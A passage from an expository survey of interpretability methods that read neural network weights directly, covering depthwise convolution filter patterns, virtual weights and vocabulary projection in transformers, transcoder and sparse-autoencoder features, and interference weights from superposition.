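where the sum runs over the input channels c, ∗ means convolution, D[c] is the one grid for channel c, and P[k, c] is a single mixing weight. With 384 channels in and out and a 7 × 7 window, an ordinary convolution needs about 7.2 million weights. The two steps together need 18,816 + 147,456 = 166,272.

A depthwise grid shows how the network combines neighbouring positions of one channel, even if nobody knows what the channel represents. *Unveiling the Unseen* (Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues, 2024) compared depthwise grids with ordinary ones across many trained networks. Depthwise grids had clear patterns even in the deepest layers, whereas random samples of ordinary grids had no visible structure beyond the early layers.

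The contrast depends partly on how one displays the weights. *Rethinking Depthwise Separable Convolutions* (2020) found that, in VGG-19, Inception v2 and ResNet-50, the grids within a single filter often repeat a common "blueprint" at different strengths. The curve circuit in InceptionV1 also consists of ordinary convolutions, and its structure becomes visible once someone matches up the right neurons.

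### Sorting a million filters

Babaiee and colleagues collected over a million 5 × 5 depthwise grids and over a million 7 × 7 ones. They subtracted each grid's average from its values and scaled the grids to the same length, so that only their shape mattered. They then trained an autoencoder to compress each grid into a single number between 0 and 1 and reconstruct the grid from it. Decoding 500 evenly spaced numbers produced a spectrum of shapes, which the researchers divided into ten main classes by eye.

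Most of these classes resemble a difference of Gaussians or one of its derivatives. A Gaussian is a bell-shaped bump, and subtracting a wide one from a narrow one leaves a positive centre with a negative surround. The first derivative is positive on one side and negative on the other, like an edge detector. Neuroscientists use similar functions to model cells in the visual system. Two other classes are crosses, which become more common in the later layers of ConvNeXt V2 and have no established formula.

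To classify a real filter, the researchers compared it with 10,000 decoded shapes and accepted the best match if its cosine dissimilarity was below a threshold. They classified 97% of the 6,624 filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, but 81% in HorNet Tiny and 57% in a version of ConvMixer.

The threshold for 7 × 7 filters was a dissimilarity of 0.3, which is fairly generous, so a classified filter can differ noticeably from the pattern it matches. If dissimilarity means one minus the cosine, a filter at the threshold has a cosine of 0.7 with its match, and the matched shape accounts for only 0.7², or 49%, of the filter's squared variation. A random 7 × 7 grid would still be very unlikely to match this well, so the patterns are real.

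Comparisons within some model families count against the researchers' suggestion that filters become more regular as models improve. ConvNeXt V2 Huge is more accurate than the Tiny version when both are trained on the standard ImageNet set, yet the researchers could classify only 82% of the Huge version's filters. For MogaNet, the proportion falls from 81% in the Tiny version to 55% in the largest.

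Training data also matters. ConvMixer's filters showed no clear patterns after training on CIFAR-10, a small dataset with ten classes, or on only ten ImageNet classes without measures against overfitting. The architecture alone therefore doesn't produce the patterns. The researchers also can't explain some exceptions, such as one layer of HorNet Tiny in which almost no filters fit the pattern classes.

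### Replacing the filters with eight shapes

A classification by shape doesn't show whether the differences within a class matter to the network. Babaiee and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, tested this by replacing every filter with the closest match from a small set. For a filter f and a candidate shape s, the replacement is

f ≈ a·s + b

where a and b are chosen by least squares for each filter. A negative a reverses the shape, so one shape can represent both a bright centre and a dark one. Each replacement keeps two numbers and a choice of shape instead of 49 separate weights.

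The researchers began with 50 shapes sampled evenly from an autoencoder's spectrum. They repeatedly dropped the shape whose removal hurt ConvNeXt V2 Tiny's accuracy least, added new candidates close to the ten best, and searched again. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about eight shapes remained. The table shows ImageNet accuracy without retraining after the replacement.

| Model | Number of filters | Original | 50 even samples | 10 even samples | 8 from the search | 8 random |
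|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 6,624 | 83.0% | 75.4% | 1.0% | 76.7% | 0.1% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Huge | 49,632 | 86.3% | 84.0% | 2.0% | 82.8% | 0.1% |
| HorNet Small | 17,232 | 83.5% | 81.3% | 70.5% | 78.1% | 1.0% |

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so guessing would achieve 0.1% accuracy. The failure of random filters mainly shows that a trained network can't tolerate poor substitutes, since ten evenly sampled shapes also ruin the ConvNeXt models. This makes the success of the eight selected shapes more impressive. The search used only ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, so the HorNet results are a useful check that the shapes aren't specific to that network.

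Replacing the filters with these eight shapes still lowers ConvNeXt V2 Tiny's accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, so the trained network relies on some of the details that the shapes leave out. Networks trained from the start with the eight shapes fixed reach over 80% accuracy on ImageNet, which suggests that the other weights can largely adapt to the simpler filters.

*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) describes the eight shapes with formulas. Two are centred first derivatives, one horizontal and one vertical. Four are off-centre differences between neighbouring positions, one is a blob and one sharpens the image. For a derivative of a Gaussian, the spread of the absolute weights should be twice as large along one axis as along the other. The measured ratios for the two centred derivatives were about 2.1 and 2.0. The off-centre filters didn't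 fit this rule, so the researchers modelled them separately. In a reduced version of ConvNeXt, filters computed from the formulas gave almost the same accuracy as learned ones.

### Moving filters between networks

Babaiee and colleagues, in *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis* (2025), propose that networks tend to learn the same general sets of depthwise filters whatever the dataset, task or architecture. To test this, they trained a ConvNeXt Tiny network on ImageNet's man-made objects and copied its depthwise filters into a new network. They froze these filters and trained the other weights on natural objects. The new network reached 86.9% accuracy, the same as a network that learned its own filters.

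But the new network's accuracy hardly depended on which filter went where. It was still 86.2% after the researchers shuffled the filters across layers, and 86.9% when they reused the first three layers' filters throughout the network. They take this as evidence that the filters are general. It could also mean that a network with trainable pointwise layers can adapt to many sets of filters. Comparing the results with frozen random filters would help distinguish these explanations.

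Transfers between smaller datasets show that the source of the filters can matter. A small ConvNeXt network trained on about 4,000 photographs of pets reached 36.3%. Freezing its learned filters and retraining the rest of the network raised this to 52.4%. The second figure is the fairer baseline because the transferred filters had also been trained beforehand. Filters transferred from a network trained on food photographs gave 61.9%, and those from a network trained on hand-drawn sketches gave 63.9%.

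Filters from larger datasets generally worked better, even when the subject was unrelated. Filters from a dataset of about 2,000 flower photographs reduced accuracy on food by 8.2 points. ImageNet's filters were an exception on pets, where they gave only 56.0% accuracy despite coming from over a million images. The hypothesis therefore probably holds only if the training data is large or varied enough.

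The pointwise weights behaved very differently. When the researchers froze a food classifier's own pointwise weights and retrained the rest, accuracy fell from 87.6% to 63.6%. They point out that the drop doesn't prove the pointwise weights are specialised, because freezing them may make the other weights hard to train.

Most of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny's learned computation may be in its pointwise layers. Its 6,624 depthwise filters contain about 325,000 weights, just over 1% of the model's 28 million parameters. A pointwise weight has no spatial pattern to recognise, so interpreting it requires labels for the channels it connects.

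## Reading transformer weights without running the model

Transformers, the networks behind language models and many recent image models, apply the same weight matrices at every position. Like pointwise weights, these matrices have no spatial pattern, so researchers often multiply them together until one end of the resulting connection is something with a known meaning, such as a word. Many of these products are exact or nearly exact.

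### The residual stream

A transformer first splits its input into tokens. In a language model, these are words or pieces of words, and in a vision transformer they are square patches of the image. The model represents each token as a vector, x₀, and every layer adds to it:

x = x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

Each a comes from an attention layer, which moves information between tokens. Each m comes from an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which consists of ordinary neurons and processes each token separately. The running sum is called the residual stream.

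Suppose a neuron in layer 3 has output weights w and activation h, so it adds h·w to the stream. A neuron in layer 9 reads the stream with input weights r. The first neuron then contributes

h × (w · r)

to the second neuron's weighted sum. For example, if w = (1, 2, 0) and r = (3, −1, 4), then w · r = 3 − 2 + 0 = 1, and an activation of 5 contributes 5. The number w · r depends only on the weights.

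Calculating the expanded weights of InceptionV1 meant ignoring a ReLU between the layers, whereas the only non-linear step on the direct route in the transformer is normalisation. However, w · r does not include the indirect effect that the neuron in layer 3 can have on the one in layer 9 by changing what the layers in between add to the stream.

### Where an attention head looks and what it copies

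An attention layer contains several heads. Each head uses one set of weights to determine which tokens to take information from and another to determine what to copy from them. Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) introduced this division to much of the field.

The head computes a score for how much token t should attend to token s:

score(t, s) = (x_t W_Q) · (x_s W_K) / √d = x_t (W_Q W_Kᵀ) x_sᵀ / √d

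Here W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices, and d is the number of dimensions the head uses internally, often 64. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The query-key product, W_Q W_Kᵀ, determines which tokens the head attends to. Many recent language models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so their query-key product changes with the distance between tokens.

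If token t gives token s a share of A, the head adds

A · x_s W_V W_O

to token t's stream. W_V W_O is the value-output product, which determines what the head copies. W_V compresses the stream to d numbers and W_O expands them again, much like a bottleneck in InceptionV1. No ReLU separates the two matrices, so their product is exact.

The numbers between W_V and W_O have no fixed meaning, as in a bottleneck without a ReLU, so we should read the product of the two matrices instead of either one alone. The product shows only what the head would copy from a token it attends to, because the attention share A depends on the input.

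### Virtual weights

A virtual weight is the direct linear effect of one component on another through the residual stream. We can calculate it by multiplying together the weights of any component that writes to the stream and any later one that reads from it.

| Writer | Reader | Product | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron with output weights w | Later neuron with input weights r | w · r | How strongly the first neuron excites or inhibits the second |
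| Token with embedding e | Neuron with input weights r | e · r | How strongly the token excites or inhibits the neuron |
| Neuron with output weights w | Unembedding matrix U | wU | How the neuron changes the score of each possible next token |
| Neuron with output weights w, through a head | Later neuron with input weights r | w W_V W_O · r | The neuron's effect at another token, if the head attends to it |

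The embedding is the vector that represents a token as it enters the model, and the unembedding matrix turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The number of virtual weights grows quickly. Two layers of 10,000 neurons have 100 million virtual weights between them. Some of the largest are interference that doesn't help the model.

### What normalisation changes

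A transformer normalises the stream before a component reads it. The usual method, layer normalisation, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds a learned constant. Researchers can fold the learned numbers into the next weight matrix. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) does this for an image model. Subtracting the average is also linear, but dividing by the standard deviation isn't, because the divisor depends on everything in the stream at that token.

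Suppose two neurons would contribute 6 and −2 to a later neuron without the division. Dividing by 2 makes these contributions 3 and −1, and dividing by 4 makes them 1.5 and −0.5. The signs and the ratio stay the same, so virtual weights still allow a fair comparison of contributions to one neuron at one token, but they don't give a contribution's absolute size. A component that adds a large vector can increase the divisor and weaken every other contribution, and this effect doesn't appear in any virtual weight.

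One remedy is to run the model on an input, measure the divisor and treat it as constant. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) does this when tracing contributions on particular prompts. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) instead normalises each feature's output weights as if nothing else were in the stream. This avoids running the model, but the divisor differs from the one the model would use on a real input.

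### Projecting a neuron onto the vocabulary

The unembedding matrix U has one column for each token. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by it gives

z = wU

which contains one number per token. The largest numbers belong to the tokens the neuron promotes most, and the most negative ones to those it suppresses most.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions, the vocabulary has three tokens, and a neuron's output weights are (2, −1). Ignoring normalisation, and assuming that everything else in the model gives the three tokens equal scores, the neuron has these effects:

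| Token | Column of U | Entry in z | Probability if activation is 0.5 | Probability if activation is −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 2 | 60% | 4% |
| dog | (1, 1) | 1 | 37% | 7% |
| Paris | (−1, 2) | −4 | 3% | 88% |

This neuron promotes the pet-related tokens at the top of the list when its activation is positive, but a negative activation reverses the signs and promotes "Paris". Neurons with a ReLU can't have negative activations, but those in many current language models can, so both ends of the list matter.

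The same method works for input weights. Multiplying them by the token embeddings shows which tokens excite the neuron directly. In both cases, the method works best when the direct route matters most. An early-layer neuron may affect the output mainly through later layers, and its top tokens may then reveal little about its function.

### Separating the concepts in one neuron

If a neuron is polysemantic, its projection mixes several concepts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method meant to separate them. It searches for directions close to the neuron's weights that strongly affect only a few tokens.

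The search relies on kurtosis, a measure of how far a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values:

kurtosis(z) = average of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

where μ is the mean of z and σ its standard deviation. Suppose the vocabulary has 100 tokens. A direction that raises one token's score by 1 and leaves the rest alone has a kurtosis of about 95. A direction that raises two tokens has a kurtosis of about 45, and one that raises half the vocabulary has a kurtosis of −2. If a neuron promotes two unrelated tokens, we can therefore increase the kurtosis by turning its weights towards either token alone.

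Avrahamy and colleagues first checked whether a neuron's kurtosis is related to its having a single meaning. Earlier researchers had identified neurons that each promote one concept. The median neuron of this kind had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. In another model, OLMo-2-7B, kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early on, so the high kurtosis must come from training.

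For a weight vector w, ROTATE works as follows:

1. Choose a random vector h and use it to reflect w, which gives a new vector v of the same length.
2. Calculate vU, the effect of v on every token.
3. Adjust h by gradient descent to reduce 1 − cos(v, w) − λ·log(1 + kurtosis(vU)). The cosine keeps v close to w, the kurtosis term favours directions that affect few tokens, and λ sets the balance between them.
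4. Save v, then mask the tokens it affects most so that the next search has to find something else.
5. Repeat up to 50 times.

Despite its name, the method uses a reflection rather than a rotation. This doesn't restrict the search, because a reflection can turn w into any other vector of the same length. Avrahamy and colleagues found that using two reflections, which together make a true rotation, gave almost identical results. They call the directions the method finds "vocabulary channels", which are unrelated to the channels of a convolutional layer.

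The results were fairly stable. Across runs from four random starting points on 50 neurons, the matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.9. Together, the 50 directions for a neuron reconstruct its weight vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95, but the reconstruction is weak evidence that the directions are meaningful. If 50 vectors each had a cosine similarity of only 0.3 with the neuron's weight vector, and otherwise pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.91 with it.

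The directions also reveal tokens that plain projection doesn't. For 20 neurons in Gemma-2-2B, 97% of the directions' top tokens were outside the neuron's own top 200. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to what random tokens would give. Plain projection of the neuron gives little support to these labels, so the evidence for them has to come from the neuron's behaviour.

### Testing ROTATE's directions

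Avrahamy and colleagues compared ROTATE with directions from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream, testing 100 random neurons in each of four layers. A language model wrote a description of each direction, then generated 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that didn't. A direction passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others.

| Share of directions that passed | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 |
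|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 71% | 58% | 46% | 47% |
| Sparse autoencoder, described in the same way | 49% | 46% | 34% | 37% |
| Random baseline | 25% | 20% | 17% | 24% |

The random baseline matters because it passes more often than the 5% expected from the test's significance level. This may be because texts about almost any specific subject activate a neuron more than neutral texts do. ROTATE still does much better than the baseline, although more than half of its directions fail in Gemma.

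ROTATE finds its directions from weights alone, but the descriptions in this test were also based on texts that activated the neuron. The test therefore supports the directions but doesn't show that someone could have labelled them correctly from the weights alone. The descriptions of the sparse-autoencoder directions in the table also drew on such texts, so the texts don't explain ROTATE's advantage.

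The researchers also removed individual directions from the neuron's input weights w. For each text, they found the direction v that best matched the residual stream x. Removing that direction reduced the neuron's activation almost to zero, while removing others hardly changed it. Some of this difference is expected, because they chose the v with the largest v · x, and removing v subtracts (w · v)(v · x) from the neuron's weighted sum. But that choice alone doesn't guarantee a drop almost to zero.

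For the output weights, the model was asked to put a neuron's weights into words, with and without a given direction. Removing a direction made its top tokens 87% to 90% less frequent, while removing a different direction made them 14% to 24% more frequent. The directions are therefore at least partly separable.

Like the neuron in the three-token example, neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B does different things depending on the sign of its activation. The activation is positive on text about negation and polarity, such as code with comparison operators, and negative on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". ROTATE found separate directions for "negative" and "until" in the neuron's input weights. In the output weights, it found a direction that promotes "negative" and "positive" when the activation is positive, and others that promote "until" and "waiting" when it is negative.

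The method can't find functions that are unrelated to particular tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues give the examples of tracking position and adjusting the model's confidence.

### Singular vectors

SVD can also break a transformer's weight matrices into simple parts. For a head's value-output product, it gives

x W_V W_O = σ₁(x · u₁)v₁ + σ₂(x · u₂)v₂ + …

Each u is a direction the head reads, the matching v is the direction it writes, and σ is the strength of the connection. A head with an internal width of 64 has at most 64 such connections.

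In 2022, researchers projected the singular vectors of language models' weight matrices onto the vocabulary and claimed that many were highly interpretable. *Six and a Half Intuitions for SVD* repeats the claim that these vectors align with meaningful directions in the residual stream. In a forum comment, Brown described related results for VGG-16, a convolutional image classifier whose singular directions were sometimes easier to interpret than its neurons. But the direction with the largest singular value was systematically harder to interpret and tended to represent something like fur or hair, which is common to many classes.

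The size of a singular value is therefore an unreliable guide to whether its direction has a clear meaning or is noise. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) compared transformers' singular values with those expected from random matrices. It found departures at both ends of the range, and the associated vectors overlapped with important directions in the activations. Singular vectors are also not always unique, and the documentation for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, which computes them, warns that numerical instability can give different results on different devices.

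### Naming the singular vectors of CLIP

Gentile and colleagues applied SVD to the image side of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They studied the last four layers of a version with 24 layers and 16 heads per layer. Each head has 64 singular vectors on the output side, which gives 4 × 16 × 64 = 4,096 in total.

An image model has no vocabulary to project onto, but CLIP places images and text in the same space. So the researchers projected each singular vector into that space and compared it with the embeddings of words and phrases from ConceptNet, a large database of concepts. Listing only the most similar phrases can miss part of a vector's meaning. For example, the phrases closest to a vector for a red apple might all be about apples, with none about the colour red.

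Their method therefore builds up a combination of phrases. It chooses the phrase closest to the vector, works out how much of the vector the phrase accounts for, and looks for another phrase to explain the remainder. It scores each candidate by

similarity to the remainder + λ × average similarity to the phrases already chosen

The second term favours related phrases, so that the list makes sense as a whole. One vector in layer 22 gave "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter". Another in layer 20 gave "two girls", "doublepack" and "comedy duos", which suggests that this vector represents pairs.

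A language model rated the lists for coherence, but the method favours related phrases, which in itself raises the ratings. A vector with two unrelated meanings could still get a coherent list that describes only one of them. A better check is to replace the vectors with their reconstructions from phrases. Doing this throughout the last layer hardly changed CLIP's accuracy on several classification tasks.

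The strongest test used Waterbirds, a set of photographs of birds against backgrounds that don't match their habitats. Gentile and colleagues removed the singular vectors whose phrases described backgrounds, by setting their singular values to zero. If the phrases were accurate, CLIP should then have relied less on the background.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
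| Original | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Same number of random vectors removed | 72.0% | 45.1% |
| Whole heads removed, based on activations | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| Background vectors removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

Removing randomly chosen vectors as a control didn't help, so the labels must carry information about what the vectors do. But removing whole heads gave most of the same improvement. Removing individual vectors instead added only 0.9 points overall and 2.6 on the worst group.

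Other edits had much smaller effects. Increasing the singular values of relevant vectors and reducing those of irrelevant ones improved accuracy by 1.0 point on flowers, 0.3 on aircraft and 0.8 on textures. Removing vectors associated with nudity and violence raised the share of unsafe queries that retrieved safe content from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. So even when a singular vector is labelled correctly, removing it may not remove the concept, perhaps because other components also represent that concept.

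Gentile and colleagues call their method data-free because it finds and names the vectors without running images through the model. It does need a list of concepts and CLIP's text encoder, which is already aligned with the image encoder through training on captioned images.

### From feature to feature through transcoders

MLP neurons are often polysemantic, so a virtual weight between two of them can be as hard to interpret as a weight between two polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1. A transcoder can help. This is a wider, sparsely active substitute that researchers train to imitate an MLP layer. Each of its features has an encoder vector e, which reads from the residual stream, and a decoder vector d, which writes to it. Leaving out normalisation, an earlier feature contributes

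activation of the earlier feature × (d · e)

to a later one at the same token, where d belongs to the earlier feature and e to the later one. Only the first factor depends on the input. The virtual weight d · e describes the transcoders, however, and describes the original model only as well as they imitate it.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues use these weights in a method called WeightLens, which describes each feature by the tokens that activate it. It starts with the earliest layer and has three steps:

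1. Project the feature's encoder vector onto the token embeddings and keep the tokens with exceptionally high scores. In Gemma-2-2B, this means at least 4.5 standard deviations from the mean.
2. Find features in earlier layers with exceptionally strong virtual weights to this one, using a threshold of three standard deviations, and add the tokens already found for them.
3. Run the model on each candidate token alone, and keep only those that activate the feature.

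With the third step, WeightLens doesn't rely on weights alone. The check is necessary because even strict thresholds let some noise through. If scores were normally distributed, about one of Gemma's 256,000 tokens would be more than 4.5 standard deviations above the mean by chance, and about 22 of the roughly 16,000 features in each earlier layer would exceed the threshold of three.

The tokens with the strongest weights for a feature can be misleading. Feature 8684 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B activates on forms of the word "all", but its strongest token weights are for "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", which look random and don't activate the feature when the model runs on them.

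The virtual weights from earlier features provide a better explanation. One of the strongest comes from feature 8684 in layer 18, whose top tokens are "All", "all" and "ALL" (the layer 20 feature has the same number by coincidence). On the prompt "The team completed all", this feature contributed 8.03 to the layer 20 feature, and the embedding of "all" contributed 8.91. The token "all" can contribute this much without being among the layer 20 feature's top tokens because projection ranks the whole vocabulary and omits routes through attention heads.

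The check can also discard real connections. Feature 9607 in layer 3 activates on code that uses a plotting library. It has a strong and seemingly reasonable virtual weight from a feature for words such as "plots", but those words alone don't activate it. WeightLens therefore discards the connection to plotting and keeps the unrelated token "receptor", which does activate the feature.

WeightLens found at least one valid description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share was lowest in the middle layers, where many features depend on context. A language model rated the descriptions for about 250 Gemma features per layer as at least as clear as descriptions based on texts that activate the features. However, the text-based descriptions covered more of what activated the features.

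### Sparse-autoencoder features

Liu and Deng apply similar methods to the features of sparse autoencoders, which also have an encoder vector and a decoder vector. They study two sizes of Gemma-2 and one Llama model, projecting the encoder vector onto the token embeddings and the decoder vector onto the unembedding matrix. They count a feature as "semantic" if its top ten tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its effect is concentrated on few tokens.

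By this definition, about a quarter of features in the Gemma models are semantic on the output side. This share depends heavily on the thresholds for the three measures, each of which the researchers set at the measure's median in one layer. In that layer, 12.5% of features would pass all three thresholds if the measures were independent, and 50% would if they agreed perfectly. The comparison between layers is more informative. In Gemma, semantic features are most common in the first and last layers. In Llama, features in early layers align with input tokens and those in late layers with output tokens.

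Liu and Deng attribute this difference to Gemma using the same matrix for its embeddings and unembeddings, while Llama has separate ones. This is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways, so comparing three models from two families can't isolate the cause. Training otherwise identical models with shared and separate matrices would be a better test.

Liu and Deng also multiply decoder vectors by the next layer's query and key matrices, which gives an attention score for every pair of features. For some query features, a head would give over 95% of its attention to ten other features. In Gemma, the number of these query features rises and falls every two layers. This matches Gemma's design, which alternates between attention to nearby tokens and attention to the whole text. They found no such pattern in Llama, which doesn't alternate in this way. The calculation treats each feature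 as if it were the only one at its token, so the exact percentages may not apply to real text.

The researchers therefore removed features while the model processed text that activated them. Removing specialised query features typically changed attention at least 43 times as much as removing comparison features with decoder vectors of similar length. Removing semantic features changed the score of their top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. We would expect some effect on that token, since the researchers selected these features for their direct effect on tokens, but the test shows that later layers don't cancel it out.

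Reading both sides of a feature is worthwhile because they often differ. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used an automated agent to describe what activates sparse-autoencoder features and how they affect the output. Among features with reliable descriptions of both, 70.7% had two different meanings. A label based on the encoder vector alone could therefore be a poor guide to the feature's effect.

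The decoder vector is also limited because it gives only one fixed direct effect. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang and Chatterjee, 2026) reports that few features have a consistent effect along a single direction after later layers have processed them. Features tied to fixed information, such as facts, were more regular than those involved in operations that depend on context. A decoder vector's top tokens are therefore likely to be a better guide to features tied to fixed information.

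## Large weights that do not help the model

Even if a transcoder gives every feature a clear meaning, the virtual weights between features can be misleading. Because of superposition, the features' vectors overlap in the residual stream, and each overlap creates a virtual weight whether or not it is useful to the model. Researchers call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Some interference weights are very large, so ignoring small virtual weights does not remove all the interference.

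### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a residual stream has only two dimensions but has to carry three unrelated features. The best arrangement is to spread them out as three arrows of length 1, 120 degrees apart:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), v₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

If a later layer reads each feature with the same vector that wrote it, the virtual weight from one feature to another is the dot product of their vectors. For arrows of length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between them, and the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. The nine virtual weights are therefore

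(1, −0.5, −0.5)
(−0.5, 1, −0.5)
(−0.5, −0.5, 1)

The model needs only the 1s on the diagonal, which copy each feature. Each −0.5 exists only because three arrows in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to each other, even though it looks like a fairly strong inhibitory connection.

These weights often do no harm. If only feature 1 is active, the later layer receives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns the negative numbers into zero. But if features 1 and 2 are both active, it receives 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come through at half strength.

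The problem is also unavoidable in larger models. For n vectors of length 1 in d dimensions, the squares of the unwanted weights add up to at least n²/d − n. For three vectors in a plane, this minimum is 1.5, which is the total for six unwanted weights whose squares are each 0.25. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the minimum is 400 spread over 9,900 weights, so the typical weight has a size of about 0.2. Training can change which pairs overlap, but it can't reduce the total below this minimum.

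In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Olah extended the idea to connections between two layers that both have overlapping features, and called this weight superposition. An intended connection also creates a weight between every other pair of features, equal to the connection's strength times the overlap at each end. Suppose both layers use the three arrows above, and the only intended connection has strength 1 and runs from feature 1 to its counterpart in the next layer. Feature 2 also gets a weight of −0.5 to feature 1's counterpart, and a weight of (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25 to its own counterpart.

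Olah noticed that this kind of interference can help. If the model needs all three features to connect to their counterparts, the three connections reinforce one another, and each has a total strength of 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5.

### A toy model with a known answer

It is hard to identify interference in a real model, because nobody knows which connections the model needs. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, avoided this difficulty by training a small network to copy 100 features through 20 dimensions:

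x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each feature was active 2% of the time. The matrix WᵀW contains the virtual weights, and since the task is only to copy, the useful ones should be on its diagonal. The researchers removed each weight in turn and measured the change in the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce.

They also trained a second copy from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. After longer training, the useful weights agreed perfectly, but the interference weights still didn't. Josh Batson had earlier noticed a similar pattern between two real language models, which suggested that some of their weights might be interference.

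A cut-off by size would separate the two kinds of weight fairly well in this toy model, but not in real ones, where they overlap in size. The researchers therefore built a harder version, in which the network has to imitate

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

where A is a random matrix, mostly zeros, that specifies which features should affect which. With 128 features in 16 dimensions, many useful weights were no larger than the interference weights. The researchers couldn't get all the behaviour they wanted to last until training converged, however, and they ask readers to treat the whole note as preliminary.

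Interference can be defined in two ways. The first definition compares each weight with its ideal value, which is the value the model would learn if every feature had its own dimension. The second counts a weight as interference only if removing it doesn't make the loss worse. If the ideal weight is 1 and the observed weight is 0.6, the first definition counts the missing 0.4 as interference, while the second counts the whole weight as real as long as removing it would make the loss worse.

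Interference weights still affect the model's output under either definition. One hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a model fail. Filtering them out may therefore be reasonable for seeing what a model has learned, but less reasonable for predicting its mistakes. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore these weights, though they aren't fully convinced.

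### Weighting by co-activation

Applying either definition to every virtual weight in a large model would take too much compute. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a score that takes less compute, based on how often features are active together.

Researchers studied an 18-layer language model using a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later ones. One feature promotes the names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights connect it to features with no clear relation to games. In a sample of 1,000 features, a significant proportion of even the positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Such weights probably never have any effect. The researchers call this evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, because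 those tokens may have missed rare texts that activate both features.

Their first score, expected residual attribution (ERA), multiplies the virtual weight V by the source feature's average activation, counting it as zero whenever the target is inactive. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already used the same quantity. The second score gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active, because weak activations are often polysemantic:

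TWERA = V × (average of aₛaₜ) / (average of aₜ)

where aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and the target. The name stands for target-weighted ERA. Suppose a target has incoming weights of 3, 1 and 0.02. While the target is active, at a constant level, the three sources have average activations of 0, 0.5 and 40. Their TWERA scores are 0, 0.5 and 0.8. The largest weight drops out because its source is never active at the right time.

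When the researchers ranked the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of them made sense. But the smallest weight in the example now has the highest score, and Ameisen and colleagues found that many extremely small weights rose to the top in this way. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that the scores can differ greatly from the original weights and depend on the dataset. TWERA also gives a score of zero to an inhibitory connection that always keeps its target inactive, because the two features are never active together.

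A sensible-looking list is also weak evidence that the weights matter. Features that are often active together tend to concern the same subject, so they would look related even if the score ignored the weights. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* tests this in vision transformers with a simpler score. It multiplies each virtual weight by the proportion of cases where both features are active. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, the researchers chose the ten earlier features with the strongest connections, replaced their activations with averages, and measured accuracy.

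| Features replaced | CLIP | DINO | Supervised vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 76% | 70% |
| Random | 66% | 73% | 66% |
| Highest virtual weight | 48% | 67% | 60% |
| Highest co-activation | 50% | 72% | 62% |
| Highest product of the two | 22% | 62% | 44% |

The combined score found more important features than either part alone, so the virtual weights contain information that co-activation lacks. The result is much clearer for CLIP and the supervised model than for DINO, where the combined score beat the raw weights by only five points. Replacing random features moved CLIP's accuracy by six points, in the wrong direction, so DINO's five-point difference could be noise.

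A narrower dataset can also reduce interference. Ameisen and colleagues used 10,000 addition prompts with two numbers from 0 to 99, and kept only features active on at least ten of the prompts. Most of the virtual weights between these features were interpretable without reweighting.

### A model small enough to measure

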